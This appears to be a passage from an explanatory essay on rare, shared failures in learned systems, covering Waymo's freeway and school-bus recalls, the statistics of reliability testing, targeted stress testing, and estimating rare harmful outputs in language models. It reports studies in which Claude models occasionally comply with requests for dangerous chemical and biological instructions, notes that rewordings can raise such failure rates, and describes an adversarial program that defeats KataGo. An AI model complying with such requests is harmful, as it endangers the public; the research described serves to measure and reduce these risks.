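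According to Rivers, another Waymo met a police "traffic break" on Interstate 280 a day after the three cars entered the closure. In a traffic break, Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass while a crew clears the road ahead. The Waymo tried to pass on the shoulder, and the police blocked it. Hogan points out that no sign or lane marking shows a driver what to do in a traffic break. Most people who have never seen one still slow down and stay behind the police car.

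California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from November 11, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV told KQED that incidents on May 18 had been followed by restrictions and corrective actions, and that the new incidents happened after these. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. By November 17, Waymo had also suspended freeway trips in its other markets (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The ban was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California that year, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

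Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, each apparently covering all 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on a remedy. The other concerns intersections where a person directs traffic by hand, and Waymo had already finished the update for it on November 6. That recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions, but the officer was then temporarily obstructed.

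In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that it designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After the change, the software in a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes wrongly determined that the car was in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The rule about priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour before the release, but combined with the new predictions it produced a new fault in all 3,067 cars that Waymo later recalled.

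Waymo installed a fix in every car between November 5 and 17, 2025. A year later, NHTSA began reviewing whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The review does not establish that the fix failed, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

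A failure can return after a repair for several reasons. The repair may correct the software's response to only some of the situations that cause the failure. A later release may bring the fault back or introduce a different one with the same visible result. The cars may also meet the situation more often. Engineers can tell these causes apart by replaying sensor recordings of past incidents through each version of the software. If the June version handles the recordings from May correctly but fails on those from November, the update worked on the cases that prompted it, and the cars could fail in more situations than the engineers had realised.

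Incident counts alone cannot show how well the update worked, because they leave out the closures that the cars passed correctly. Waymo listed 13 construction-zone events in 38 days in the spring and 11 closed-lane events in 40 days in the autumn. These similar counts could mean that the update achieved little, but if the cars drove past ten times as many closures in the autumn, the update removed most of the failures.

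### Repairing every copy at once

Shared software also lets a company correct a fault in every car faster than a city could correct a mistaken belief in all its human drivers. Waymo's school-bus and construction-zone updates each reached every affected car in under two weeks. Waymo owns the cars, so it did not have to wait for customers to bring them to a garage.

Restricting where the cars go can be even faster. On the day of the flood incident, Waymo barred the whole fleet from higher-speed roads at times and places with an elevated risk of flooding. Such a restriction lowers Q(x), how often the cars meet the situation, without changing θ(x). It protects people only as well as the operator can predict where the situation will occur. Keeping every car off freeways reliably prevents them from entering closed freeway lanes, but weather forecasts and maps will miss some floods. Waymo described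 its flood measures as an interim remedy, and NHTSA told the company to file an amended report describing the final one.

One release can spread a new fault through the fleet at the same speed, as the school-bus case shows. Companies reduce this risk by releasing software in stages, so that a new version runs in a few cars before the rest receive it. This helps only if the fault causes a failure during the first stage and somebody notices.

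The fleet received 12 school-bus citations between September 25 and November 14, or about one every four days. If a tenth of the cars had run the new release for four weeks before the others, they would have received 0.7 citations on average at the same rate per car, and the chance of receiving none would have been about even. A longer first stage would make a citation during that stage more likely, but it would also delay any fixes in the new version for the other cars.

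An operator could also run two different systems permanently, each in half the fleet. The average number of failures would stay the same if both were equally reliable, but a fault in only one system could affect at most half the cars. The experiments on separately written programs and on different AI models suggest the two systems would still share some faults.

### The San Francisco blackout

Many copies can also fail together even when none has learned a wrong rule. In December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed. According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation at about the same time that the requests piled up, and cars waiting for an answer added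 to the traffic jams.

An example with invented numbers shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose the remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive five. A blackout raises requests to 60 a minute, so the queue grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait five minutes. If the cars had sent half as many requests, 30 a minute, there would have been almost no queue.

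As with the leap-day program, whether this counts as a systematic failure depends on what the description of the input includes. If x is one car at one dark signal, the car usually crosses without trouble, and a tester who repeated the situation with one car would probably see it succeed every time. If x also includes the number of cars already waiting for an answer, θ(x) is close to 0 when the queue is short and close to 1 when it is long. The failure would recur in any large blackout under the same arrangements, so it is systematic for the fleet and its staff together. It is also a common-mode failure, since one shared shortage stopped many cars at once. But it's misleading to call it a fault in the learned driving system, because it is sensible for one car to ask for help at an unfamiliar intersection.

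This distinction affects the choice of remedy. Hiring more remote staff would have shortened the queue during the blackout, but it would not teach a car to recognise a row of cones. Running different software in half the cars would limit some learned faults, but it would not shorten the queue if both halves asked the same staff for help equally often.

A remedy for a learned fault can also increase demand on the shared resource. Waymo responded to the construction-zone events in part by using remote assistance more when a car enters a closure. Seven cars are a small load, but a fleet that relies on remote assistance in uncertain situations depends on the cars not all needing it at once.

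### The crash record

Waymo argues that its cars are much safer than human drivers. Rivers cites the company's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Both figures come from the company, and any such comparison depends on finding human drivers on similar roads at similar times.

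If the figures are roughly right, Waymo's cars could fail together on several days and still have fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over a distance in which Waymo's cars had five. If all seven cars that entered the closed lanes on May 18 had crashed seriously, the total would have been 12, still 88% below the human figure. About 14 such days would cancel the advantage. People who care only about the total number of serious crashes therefore have good reason to accept the fleet despite its shared faults, and to repair those faults as they appear.

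A crash rate leaves out near misses, though. Waymo reported no collisions in the autumn's closed-lane incidents, so they don't affect its crash rate, even though a worker standing in the lane might have been hit. A fleet could also be safer than human drivers for nearly everyone but more dangerous for road crews working behind cones.

The California ban is consistent with both points. The DMV barred the cars from freeways, where the failures had recurred, but let them keep operating on other roads. A regulator that looked only at the overall crash rate would have had no reason to intervene. Looking only at the failures in closed lanes might have led it to stop the whole service, which would have lost the benefits on city streets.

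### Failures that nobody recorded

An incident record contains only the failures that somebody noticed and reported. The first known event caused by the school-bus fault was on September 22, 2025. It led to no citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring. The company recognised it as the first of a series only after its engineers had investigated a rise in such events. NHTSA learned of the problem from media reports and opened the investigation *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) in October.

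Counts also differ by source. Waymo reported 12 citations related to the fault, while Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools another six. Citations will be rarer than violations because they require someone to take action against the company, and the counts may cover different periods. In a letter described by The Robot Report, the Austin district said that five of its 19 incidents came after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem.

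NHTSA's filing marks its total incident count as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Outsiders therefore know that most of the counted incidents came after the fix, but not how many incidents that is. It could be six out of ten or sixty out of a hundred.

Some failures are also much easier to notice than others. When a car goes past a school bus, the bus driver and often a number of children are there to see it. An empty car that drives through a shallow flood at night may leave no trace except in the company's own data. Engineers can search those data for a kind of failure they already know about, but a search for cars passing school buses won't find cars driving into floods.

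Statisticians can sometimes estimate the number of unrecorded events by comparing two records. Suppose a company's monitoring found 20 incidents and a school district's found 25, with ten on both lists. The company found ten of the district's 25, or 40%. If it found 40% of all incidents, its 20 imply a total of 50. The two lists together contain 35, so 15 incidents would be on neither.

The estimate assumes that the two observers miss incidents independently. If both tend to miss the same inconspicuous incidents, their lists will overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate will be too low. Suppose that 20 of the 50 incidents happened where neither the company nor the district could detect them. If each found the same number as before among the other 30, about 17 would appear on both lists by chance, and the estimate would be 30.

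## Why random testing rarely finds rare faults

Companies can look for shared faults before release with random testing. Testers draw inputs from the *operational distribution* (the situations the system encounters in use, weighted by how often each occurs) and count how often the system fails. This finds common faults quickly but usually misses rare ones.

Suppose that a certain situation arises on one trip in 100,000, and that a driverless car always fails in it. If testers make 10,000 random trips, the probability that they meet the situation at least once is

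1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095.

They therefore have a 90.5% chance of seeing no failures. If the company then runs a million trips a week, its cars will fail on about ten of them.

### The rule of three

A system that fails on a share p of inputs passes n random tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

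(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. After n tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, because any higher rate would produce at least one failure in n tests more than 95% of the time.

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate is below | Chance of having met the 1-in-100,000 situation |
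| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 95% |

At a million trips a week, a failure rate just under 3 in 10,000 would still mean almost 300 failures a week. Passing 10,000 tests is also only weak evidence that the particular fault in the example is absent. A tester who thought the fault equally likely to be present or absent should lower the probability that it is present from 50% to only 47.5%.

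The rule assumes that each test is an independent random draw from the operational distribution and that somebody notices every failure. For a system like B, reruns of the same input do not count as extra tests. Treating the leap-day program's 35,040 hours without a failure as random draws would put its failure rate below about one per 11,700 hours, but the program was certain to fail on the next 29 February.

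### Systems that must almost never fail

Civil aviation requires catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems to occur less than once in a billion flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* why this requirement is reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

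Butler and Finelli (1991) calculated how long it would take to test a system that is allowed to fail on at most one ten-hour flight in a billion, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. A system exactly at that limit fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours. Waiting for the first failure would take 1,141,550 years on average with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. A single failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate. By the rule of three, showing that the system meets the requirement takes 3 × 10¹⁰ hours without a failure, or 342 years with 10,000 copies.

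Repairing faults as tests reveal them does not shorten testing time enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on six programs whose developers had removed faults one after another. One program's failure rate per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% over six versions. If it handled one input a minute and the trend continued, it would need 17 repairs to fail less than once in a billion hours. Finding the last of those faults would take 42 years, even if the tests ran a thousand times faster than normal use.

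Littlewood and Strigini express the limit in a way that is easier to remember. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees a system run for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is

t / (t + s).

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%.

An engineer may also draw confidence from the developer's record, and Littlewood and Strigini apply similar reasoning to it. If a development method has met its reliability target on all of n earlier projects, an observer with no prior opinion should put its chance of meeting the target on the next one at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the new system misses its target. Combining a good record with a long clean test increases confidence somewhat,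 but far too little to justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

Daniels and Tudor note that the standard IEC 61508 accepts that probabilistic testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. British nuclear guidance, as Littlewood and Strigini describe it, told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so the rest of the plant had to be safe enough to tolerate that failure rate.

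### How far a driverless car would have to drive

Road deaths are rare enough to cause the same difficulty in testing driverless cars. Germany had 4.0 road deaths per billion kilometres in 2019, or one per 250 million, according to Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 750 million kilometres without a death to show that their rate is lower. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 50 km/h would take 17 years. Gottschalk and colleagues cite an earlier analysis, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), which also found that hundreds of millions to billions of kilometres would be needed.

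A car exactly as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths on average over this distance. It would have only a 5% chance of causing none and so passing the test. A car ten times safer would have a 74% chance of passing.

Gottschalk and colleagues think the public will expect driverless cars to be 10 to 100 times safer than human drivers, and that perception errors should account for only part of the permitted risk. Under their most favourable assumptions, the test would require 15 billion kilometres of driving and 1.5 trillion labelled images. Labelling them would cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's GDP in 2019. Several of the assumptions are guesses, and the least favourable ones require about 15,000 times as many images, but even the lowest figure is impractical.

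Counting injuries instead of deaths makes the test feasible. Injuries are over a hundred times more common, so the required distance falls from 750 million kilometres to about six million, which a commercial fleet can cover. A low injury rate suggests a low death rate, but the death rate could still be high if the car's rare failures are unusually severe.

The whole distance also has to be driven with one version of the software. Littlewood and Strigini point out that any repair may introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and that only another long period without failures can rule this out. Waymo's school-bus fault, for example, came from a new release.

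### Testing two subsystems separately

Another proposal is to build the system from redundant parts and test each part separately. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, argued for this in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). For example, a car might have one subsystem that detects pedestrians with cameras and another that uses radar. The car brakes if either detects someone, so it misses a pedestrian only if both fail.

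Suppose a car is allowed to miss at most one pedestrian in a billion, and it misses one only when both of its detection subsystems do. If the subsystems fail independently, each is allowed to miss one in 31,623, because (1/31,623)² is about one in a billion. By the rule of three, each subsystem needs about 95,000 tests without a failure to show this, whereas testing the whole car would take three billion.

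The saving depends on independence. If each subsystem fails with probability p, and their failures have a correlation of ρ, then

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

The table shows what happens when each subsystem fails on exactly one pedestrian in 31,623.

| Correlation between failures | Pedestrians missed by both, per billion |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 317 |
| 0.6 | about 19,000 |

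If the failures of two subsystems have a correlation of even 0.01, then when one fails, the other also fails about 1% of the time. If the failures were independent, it would do so once in 31,623 times. For the target that Gottschalk and colleagues set, two independent subsystems would reduce the test data needed by a factor of about 28,700. With a correlation of 0.01, the factor is at most 100.

The team measured far higher correlations in pairs of small neural networks trained to recognise handwritten letters or objects in photographs. When both networks learned from the same data, their errors had a correlation of a little over 0.7. Training them on separate halves of the data lowered this to 0.58 for letters and about 0.65 for photographs, while changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference. Rewarding the networks for disagreeing when one was wrong brought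 the correlation for letters below 0.3, but accuracy fell from 91% to 72%.

In an experiment closer to using different sensors, five networks viewed three-dimensional digits from different angles, and their errors still had an average correlation of about 0.25. These are toy problems on which the networks often fail, so the figures may not apply to failures that happen once in 30,000 cases. A camera and a radar also differ much more than two views of the same digit do. But the correlation would have to be thousands of times lower than any of these figures for the argument to work.

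An engineer could test whether the correlation between the subsystems' failures is low enough, but Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Independent subsystems would fail together only once in a billion cases, so a tester has to examine billions of cases to know that they do not fail together more often.

Butler and Finelli had reached the same conclusion about separately written programs. In one of their examples, each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, a vote among them would fail about three times in 100 million hours. But if they actually fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would think the system over 300 times more reliable than it is. Experiments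 cannot establish independence for systems this reliable, though they can disprove it, as Knight and Leveson's did.

The case for independence therefore has to come from knowledge of how the subsystems work. Radar's immunity to glare is a reason to expect that glare won't make both subsystems fail at once, but both could still mistake a pedestrian in a wheelchair for luggage if they learned from data with few people in wheelchairs.

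### The long tail

The examples so far have involved one rare fault, but a learned system may have thousands, each of which matters little on its own. Engineers call the many rare situations that trigger these faults the *long tail*.

Two imaginary cars each fail on 1% of trips. The first has ten faults, each causing a failure on one trip in 1,000. The second has 10,000, each causing a failure on one trip in a million. Testers drive each car for 100,000 trips and repair every fault they see.

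| | Ten common faults | 10,000 rare faults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures during the tests | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Different faults seen | 10 | about 952 |
| Faults seen exactly once | 0 | about 905 |
| Failure rate after the repairs | 0% | 0.905% |

The testers of the second car do nearly a hundred times as many repairs but remove less than a tenth of the risk. They would have to drive about 693,000 trips to halve the original failure rate.

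Real software can have this kind of tail. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. They also describe a command and control system whose developers repaired it after every failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Tests tend to reveal the most frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, repairs eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

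The example may be too pessimistic about learned systems, because retraining a car to recognise one unusual vehicle could help it recognise others. It may also be too optimistic, because retraining can disturb behaviour that was previously correct, and the table does not include this effect.

### Estimating what the tests have not met

Testers can estimate how much of the tail remains without knowing how many situations it contains. Alan Turing devised the method while breaking codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. *Good–Turing estimation* uses the number of situations that have turned up exactly once. If n trips each bring one situation, and N₁ of those situations appear on no other trip, the chance that the next trip brings a new situation is about

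N₁ / n.

To see why, take a situation x that arises with frequency Q(x). It turns up exactly once in n trips with probability nQ(x)(1 − Q(x))ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all situations gives the expected value of N₁, and dividing by n leaves

Σ Q(x)(1 − Q(x))ⁿ⁻¹.

Here (1 − Q(x))ⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that x does not occur in the first n − 1 trips, and Q(x) is the probability that it occurs in the last trip. The sum is therefore the probability that the last trip encounters something new. For large n, the probability that trip n + 1 encounters something new is almost the same.

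The same calculation works for faults. The second car's tests revealed about 905 faults exactly once in 100,000 trips, which gives an estimate of 0.905%, matching the failure rate that remains after the repairs. The estimate for the first car is zero. It is therefore a bad sign if nearly every failure in a test record is different, even if the developers have repaired every fault they found.

The estimate requires random trips, so a month of driving in one city is weak evidence about another. It also depends on how finely testers classify situations. If they treat every flooded road as the same, they may find few situations that occurred only once, but recording water depth and time of day would make almost every flood unique. A new situation may not cause a failure, and the estimate does not identify the unseen situations. The 0.905% could come from 9,000 faults that each appear once in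 a million trips or from 900,000 that each appear once in a hundred million.

### Forecasting from near misses

A language model's answers vary from run to run, so a test can measure how often the model fails on a given request x. A model that refuses a dangerous request on the first try may comply once in 10,000 tries. Its failure probability θ(x) on that request is then 0.0001, and measuring it reveals a risk that a single pass would not.

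Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such warnings to predict failures in larger deployments. They measured θ(x) on a few hundred requests and took the ten highest values. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, suggests how the highest value should grow with the number of requests. In the form they used, the negative logarithm of the highest θ(x) shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold. For example, if the highest value is 10⁻⁸ among 100 requests and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, the exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 requests and 10⁻¹ for 100,000.

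The team tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When it used 900 requests to forecast the highest θ(x) among 90,000 requests, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Over a wider range of sample sizes, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the measurements had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the highest values.

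Most of these experiments measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence, because that can be calculated without generating thousands of answers. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest θ(x) would exceed one half.

Later work has reduced the computation needed to measure θ(x). *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples by using importance sampling, which draws answers from an altered model that fails more often and corrects for the alteration. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) leaves the model unaltered. It pauses many answers partway through,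 copies those that seem to be heading towards a failure, and gives each copy a smaller weight so that the estimate is right on average.

Even with more efficient measurements, the forecasts' main assumption is still that test requests come from the same distribution as requests in use. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes of wording could change θ(x) by several powers of ten. Users who phrase requests differently from the testers could therefore face a very different risk, and attackers will look for wordings that work. Jones and colleagues did not test such shifts, and their largest forecasts covered only about a thousand times as many requests as the test.

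The method also needs near misses. If the test set contains none of the inputs on which system B fails, every measurement is zero and the method has nothing to extrapolate from.

### Looking inside the model

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied models that behave like system B. They set the temperature to zero and tried to estimate how often a random input would make the model choose a particular token. They found the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, so plain sampling would nearly always have found nothing.

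One group of methods searched for inputs that produced the token and used importance sampling to estimate how common they were. Another method recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, split each record into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method then counted how many of these would produce the token, so it did not need to find an actual input that did.

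The methods that searched for inputs gave the best estimates, followed by those that recombined internal activity. But search can fail completely when bad inputs are hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model computing a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input so that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output. One can still estimate the probability of that output by treating the hash as random.

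One weakness of recombination is that it assumes the two parts of each record are independent. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that recombination tends to overestimate the rarest probabilities. The search methods often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted all the estimates before scoring them, using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have.

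Parulekar and Liu's own method moves step by step through the model's internal activity towards states that would produce the token. Its estimates were less biased than those from recombination but more scattered. Which method is better depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. A developer worried about a catastrophe, for example, may prefer an estimate that is usually too high.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of research as "still in its infancy". Wu and Hilton studied models with at most four layers, using single-token outputs and independently drawn input tokens. Parulekar and Liu used the same setting. Neither paper tests whether the methods work on a large model or on a failure that develops over many steps, such as an agent carrying out a harmful plan.

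## Searching deliberately for failures

The system handles most inputs in a random test correctly. In *targeted testing*, the tester chooses inputs that are likely to cause a failure, even if they are rare in use. A tester who suspects that a driverless car mishandles floods can simulate a thousand floods instead of waiting for one to occur.

Testers may want to find a failure so that developers can fix its cause, or to estimate how often the system will fail in use. If 300 of 1,000 targeted tests fail, that doesn't mean the system will fail 30% of the time in use, because the tester chose tests that were likely to cause failures. Stanford AI Lab's introduction to the field also distinguishes *falsification*, which looks for any failure, from the search for the most likely failure.

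### Learning from weaker versions

A search for failures needs some hint of where to look, and a system that rarely fails provides few. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) faced this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* with a simulated humanoid robot that had learned to stand. After about 300,000 training attempts, it fell only once in 110,000 attempts. Random testing would have needed more attempts than training did to have a 95% chance of finding a single fall.

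Their solution was to train a neural network on data from earlier versions of the robot, which fell much more often. The network predicted the chance of a fall from the robot's starting pose and its stage of training. To test the finished robot, they drew many starting poses at random, tried only the one that the network rated most dangerous, and repeated this until the robot fell. This took a median of 33 attempts, while random testing took over 3,000 times as many. In a driving simulator, where a failure meant hitting a wall, the method took 5 attempts instead of 1,000.

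A simpler search reran the starting poses that had caused falls during training. It was usually faster than random testing, but it found no failures for one robot because that robot had learned to handle those poses, though it still fell from others.

The prediction method works only if the finished system fails in roughly the same situations as its weaker predecessors, so it could miss a fault that a late update introduced, like the one that caused Waymo's school-bus failures.

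### Adaptive stress testing

Uesato and colleagues chose only the starting conditions. But many failures develop over several seconds, for example when a pedestrian hesitates, a camera misjudges the distance and the car brakes late. If ten things can happen at each of 50 moments, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences, far too many to try.

*Adaptive stress testing* uses a learning algorithm to search for the most likely sequence that ends in failure. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a loop with four steps:

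1. The algorithm chooses what the surroundings do next, such as how a pedestrian moves or how large a sensor error is.
2. The simulator applies these disturbances, and the system under test responds.
3. The simulator returns the probability of the disturbances and whether a failure has occurred.
4. The algorithm receives a reward based on both, and over many simulated runs it learns to choose disturbances that earn more.

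The reward at each moment is typically the logarithm of the disturbances' probability. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the total measures how likely the whole sequence was. A run that ends without a failure also receives a penalty. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), this penalty is the distance by which the run missed a failure. Runs that come closer to failure are therefore penalized less, which guides the algorithm before it has found any failure.

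In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) explain why the search should favor likely failures. A simulator can nearly always produce a crash that no driver could avoid, for example by having an oncoming car swerve at the last moment. The search scores each crash by the natural logarithm of its probability, so if that swerve has a probability of one in a billion, it scores −20.7. A crash in which a pedestrian pauses (1 in 100) and the camera then misplaces him (1 in 200) has a probability of 1 in 20,000 and scores −9.9. The algorithm ranks the second crash higher, and that crash also gives the developers something to repair.

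Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* that an algorithm rewarded for choosing likely events may learn to choose only ordinary ones and never reach a failure. The risk is higher when engineers have no good measure of how close a run came to failing. They used an algorithm that returns to situations it has already reached and explores onwards from them. In a simulated pedestrian crossing, it found failures without such a measure, in scenarios where other learning algorithms found none.

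Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to warn pilots of impending collisions. They searched for the most likely near-collisions between two or three simulated aircraft. They also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and looked for encounters in which only the new system failed. Developers could use the same comparison to find what a software update has broken. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning discovered likelier failures than the earlier tree search, and more efficiently.

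The method treats the simulator as a black box, so it can test large systems whose inner workings nobody has modelled. But it estimates how likely each failure is from the engineers' model of the surroundings. If that model makes badly placed cones much rarer than they are on real roads, the search will underestimate how likely the failures they cause are.

The failure rate can be much higher than the probability of the most likely failure. In the pedestrian example, a thousand other sequences might also end in a crash, each with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. Together they would cause 20 times as many crashes as the 1-in-20,000 sequence. For this reason, *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues on testing autonomous systems, covers failure search and probability estimation as separate tasks within a common framework.

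### Importance sampling

A tester can estimate the failure rate in use from tests that contain far too many dangerous cases, provided that each failure is given the right weight. Let Q(x) be the frequency of input x in use, and R(x) its frequency in the tests. With n tests, the *importance sampling* estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ cᵢ Q(xᵢ)/R(xᵢ), summed over the n tests,

where cᵢ is 1 if test i fails and 0 if it passes. A failure on an input that the tests include 5,000 times too often therefore counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The estimate is right on average because the tests draw x with probability R(x), which cancels the R(x) in the weight and leaves Σ Q(x)θ(x), the failure rate in use.

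For example, suppose that a pedestrian crosses a dark, wet road on one trip in 10,000, that a car fails in 10% of these cases, and that it never fails otherwise. Its true failure rate is 1 in 100,000. Testers simulate 1,000 trips and make half of them dark, wet crossings, so each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 50 tests fail, and the estimate is

50 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00001.

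The standard error is about 14% of the estimate. Random testing would need about five million trips for the same precision.

Now suppose the car also fails on every flooded road, and it meets one on 1 trip in 50,000. The true failure rate is then 3 in 100,000. If the simulator cannot produce floods, R(x) is zero for them, and the estimate stays near 1 in 100,000 even as more tests shrink its margin of error.

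Even if the other half of the tests includes floods at about their natural frequency, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 tests contains a flood is only 1%. So 99% of the time, the estimate is about a third of the true rate. In the other 1%, a single flood failure with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 200 in 100,000, nearly 70 times the true rate. The estimates are still correct on average, but no single set of tests gives one close to the true rate.

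Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if their network rates some failing inputs as safe, a limited number of tests will often underestimate the failure rate. They expected the network to overestimate risk instead, because it learned from weaker agents, and they checked that the estimates were accurate by running millions of random tests. A developer who needs the method because random testing is impractical cannot make that check.

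Targeted testing helped less with estimating the failure rate than with finding a single failure. Uesato and colleagues needed 750 tests instead of 11,000 for the driving agent, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the robot, to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. Targeting therefore reduced the number of tests 14-fold and 34-fold, compared with 198-fold and 3,100-fold for finding one failure. The quickest way to find one failure is to keep trying the most dangerous input, but an estimate has to sample all the kinds of input that cause failures.

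The estimates were still good enough to choose between systems. When the team compared 50 versions of the robot, 36 never failed during random testing, so random testing could not rank those 36. The version chosen using targeted testing was over three times more reliable than the one chosen using random testing.

In 2023, Feng and colleagues reported larger efficiency gains for testing driverless cars in *Nature*. They trained the simulated vehicles around the car to make dangerous manoeuvres, using only the moments that mattered for safety as training data, and then corrected for how often such manoeuvres occur in normal traffic. This made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The correction relied on a model of normal traffic, so it could not account for events the model left out.

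### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

Go is a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary started from random play and played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. It had access to the neural network's evaluations of positions but not to its weights.

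The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move, a setting at which it plays well above the level of the best humans. When KataGo searched ten million steps per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

The adversary is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

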